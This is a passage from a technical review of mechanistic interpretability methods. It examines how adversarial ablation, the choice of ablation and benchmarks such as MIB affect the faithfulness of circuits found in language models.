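### Whether other circuits share the flaw

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the same problem probably affects any circuit found by masking parts of a network without adversarial ablation, including those in much of the published research. But their evidence covers only a few prompts in one small model, and the parts are all subcomponents from their own decomposition.

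The inference is most convincing for circuits found with a learned mask, where the search can assemble a new solution from the available parts. Drori found this in weight-sparse models, using different units and no adversary. Marks and colleagues choose each feature by its individual effect, so their method has less opportunity to build a circuit the model doesn't use. It can still miss parts that cancel each other out or act as backups for each other.

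VPD's own decomposition also fails if the attack runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output moved from the original model's when an optimiser chose one set of masks for all 128 texts in a batch.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means the attacked model typically gives a token about 44 per cent of the probability that the original did. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are much worse than guessing. Setting all the decomposed weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.2.

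The attacks on the pronoun graphs used only four steps. The search that produced the large graphs also used four-step attacks, so 0.443 is evidence of resistance only to a fairly weak kind of attack that the search had already used. A longer attack might well make the 150-part graph fail too.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, written for a wider audience, says that subcomponents with the right properties let researchers "be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The longer attacks are a reason to qualify this claim, because one of those properties is that the network still behaves normally whatever happens to the unimportant parts.

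#### How much robustness to ask for

Bushnaq and colleagues hold that complete robustness to adversarially chosen masks wouldn't be desirable. In a network with superposition, circuits that a text doesn't use can still add a little noise to the output. The noise from different circuits mostly cancels, so it seems reasonable to call these circuits unimportant. But an adversary can choose masks that stop the noise from cancelling, even if the decomposition is sound.

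This problem gets worse as the number of parts grows. If n parts have equal effects, half in each direction, the worst total shift is about √(3n) times the typical shift under random masks. The ratio is about 17 for 100 parts, and about 170 for VPD, where roughly 9,800 of the subcomponents in use are treated as unimportant on an average token. Real effects aren't equal or independent, but the calculation suggests that decompositions of larger models will look more fragile even if they are just as good.

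To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same masks on every text in a batch when they evaluate the whole decomposition. Masks that exploit the noise on one text should have little effect on the others, whereas a systematic fault should show up on many. But a graph for a single prompt has no other texts to share masks with, so the attack on the six-part graph could exploit noise specific to "The princess lost". Some of the graph's collapse may come from that noise rather than from missing mechanisms. The result for the bracket prompt's attention layer is less open to this doubt, because removing that layer's subcomponents from the full model ruined the prediction without any adversary.

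They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations that people would actually make. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many optimisation steps a decomposition should survive, and they admit they have no fully satisfying answer.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

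Researchers had reasons to distrust circuit scores before anyone used adversarial ablation. In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six choices that go into a faithfulness test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
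- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

A later study re-tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for sentences about Mary and John. The original test gave a score of 87 per cent, but changing the ablation could push the score above 100 per cent or below zero. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections between components at particular positions, and testing those connections gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

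The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of difference in real data. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts. They recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

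The ablation value also determines what a circuit must contain. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the position of each token. Replacing its value with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both. Setting the value to zero removes information that the program needs. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit if the test uses zeros but not if it uses values from another text, and both answers are valid.

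The 150 parts of the "her" graph are hard to compare with the 86 nodes of the best-known agreement circuit because the two methods remove parts differently. Marks and colleagues replace ablated nodes with their averages, which preserves anything constant across the prompts. Removing a weight subcomponent removes its constant contribution too. On the bracket prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but one of the last layer's attention output subcomponents, and the probability fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction, probably because it helps to set the usual size of the activations. A VPD graph has to include a part like this, while a feature circuit gets much of the same information from the averages.

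Testing nodes instead of edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component lets the circuit use connections that the search did not identify. The faithfulness test for sparse feature circuits has this weakness because it ablates only nodes.

### What the benchmarks measure

*MIB* fixes the models, tasks and replacement inputs, which leaves researchers less freedom to choose a favourable test. Its main circuit results cover whole components, the edges between them and individual coordinates of their outputs, but not SAE features. The results are still relevant to sparse feature circuits because one of the scoring methods is the version of integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues use.

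That version did best at recovering the known circuit in a specially trained model, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring the exact effect of each edge scored only 0.28. The exact method also did badly for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the Mary and John task, with a distance score of 0.49 compared with 0.01 for Marks and colleagues' version. One possible reason is that the effect of removing a single edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. However, the exact method was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. A learned mask, which considers many edges at once, wasn't the best method either, so choosing edges jointly doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

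Arad and colleagues report newer entries from three teams. One team, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, since an edge may help on some prompts and hurt on others. Their distance scores were among the best on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B they scored 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. All these evaluations replace everything outside the circuit at once, so they would not detect two edges that cancel, as with A and B.

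In a separate test, *MIB* measures whether SAE features can isolate a known concept. For example, the sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If certain features represent the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table gives the percentage of such interventions that produced the predicted result in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers. In the "supervised" column, the directions were trained to represent the concept. The methods in the other two columns select from existing coordinates or features.

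| Concept | Supervised directions | Activation coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Position of the right choice | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 |

SAE features did no better than plain coordinates and were clearly worse on the science questions. Every method performed at chance on the carry, so we can learn little about any of them from those results. The comparison is disappointing for feature-based methods, but it concerns concepts that researchers named in advance. It doesn't measure how much a feature circuit leaves out, or whether features help people find concepts they hadn't thought of.

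### Attacking a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues did not test their circuits adversarially, and we can't infer from the collapse of the six-part graph how a feature circuit would perform on such a test.

Other tests come closer to the worst case. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that circuits often fail on adversarially chosen inputs. Their test varies the input text but not the ablation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a "patching-robust" circuit as one that stays faithful for every value that activations outside the circuit could take over a whole range of inputs, and uses formal verification to prove that a circuit has this property. A proof is stronger than a failed attack, which shows only that the optimiser didn't find a damaging combination.

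An adversarial test of a feature circuit would be simple to set up. Each node outside the circuit would get a mask between 0 and 1, with 0 setting it to its average and 1 leaving it alone, and an optimiser would choose the masks that most reduce the preference for the right verb. The existing attribution scores already give a rough idea of the result. Let sᵢ be the estimated amount by which ablating node i lowers m, the model's preference for the right verb. Then

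fall in m when all outside nodes are ablated ≈ Σ sᵢ

largest fall from any combination ≈ Σ sᵢ, over the nodes with positive sᵢ only

A threshold on individual effects doesn't prevent a circuit from leaving out nodes with large combined effects that cancel. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and a circuit leaves out 100 nodes with scores of 0.05 and another 100 with scores of −0.05. If m starts at 3.5, ablating all 200 nodes leaves it there, and the circuit looks perfectly faithful. Ablating only the first hundred lowers m to about −1.5, which means the model now assigns the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one.

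The test would be most useful on the larger feature circuits, which recover most of the model's performance. The 86-node circuit's faithfulness of 0.21 already shows that much is missing. The masks should be the same across many agreement prompts, so that a large fall in m would point to a missing mechanism rather than noise on a particular sentence.
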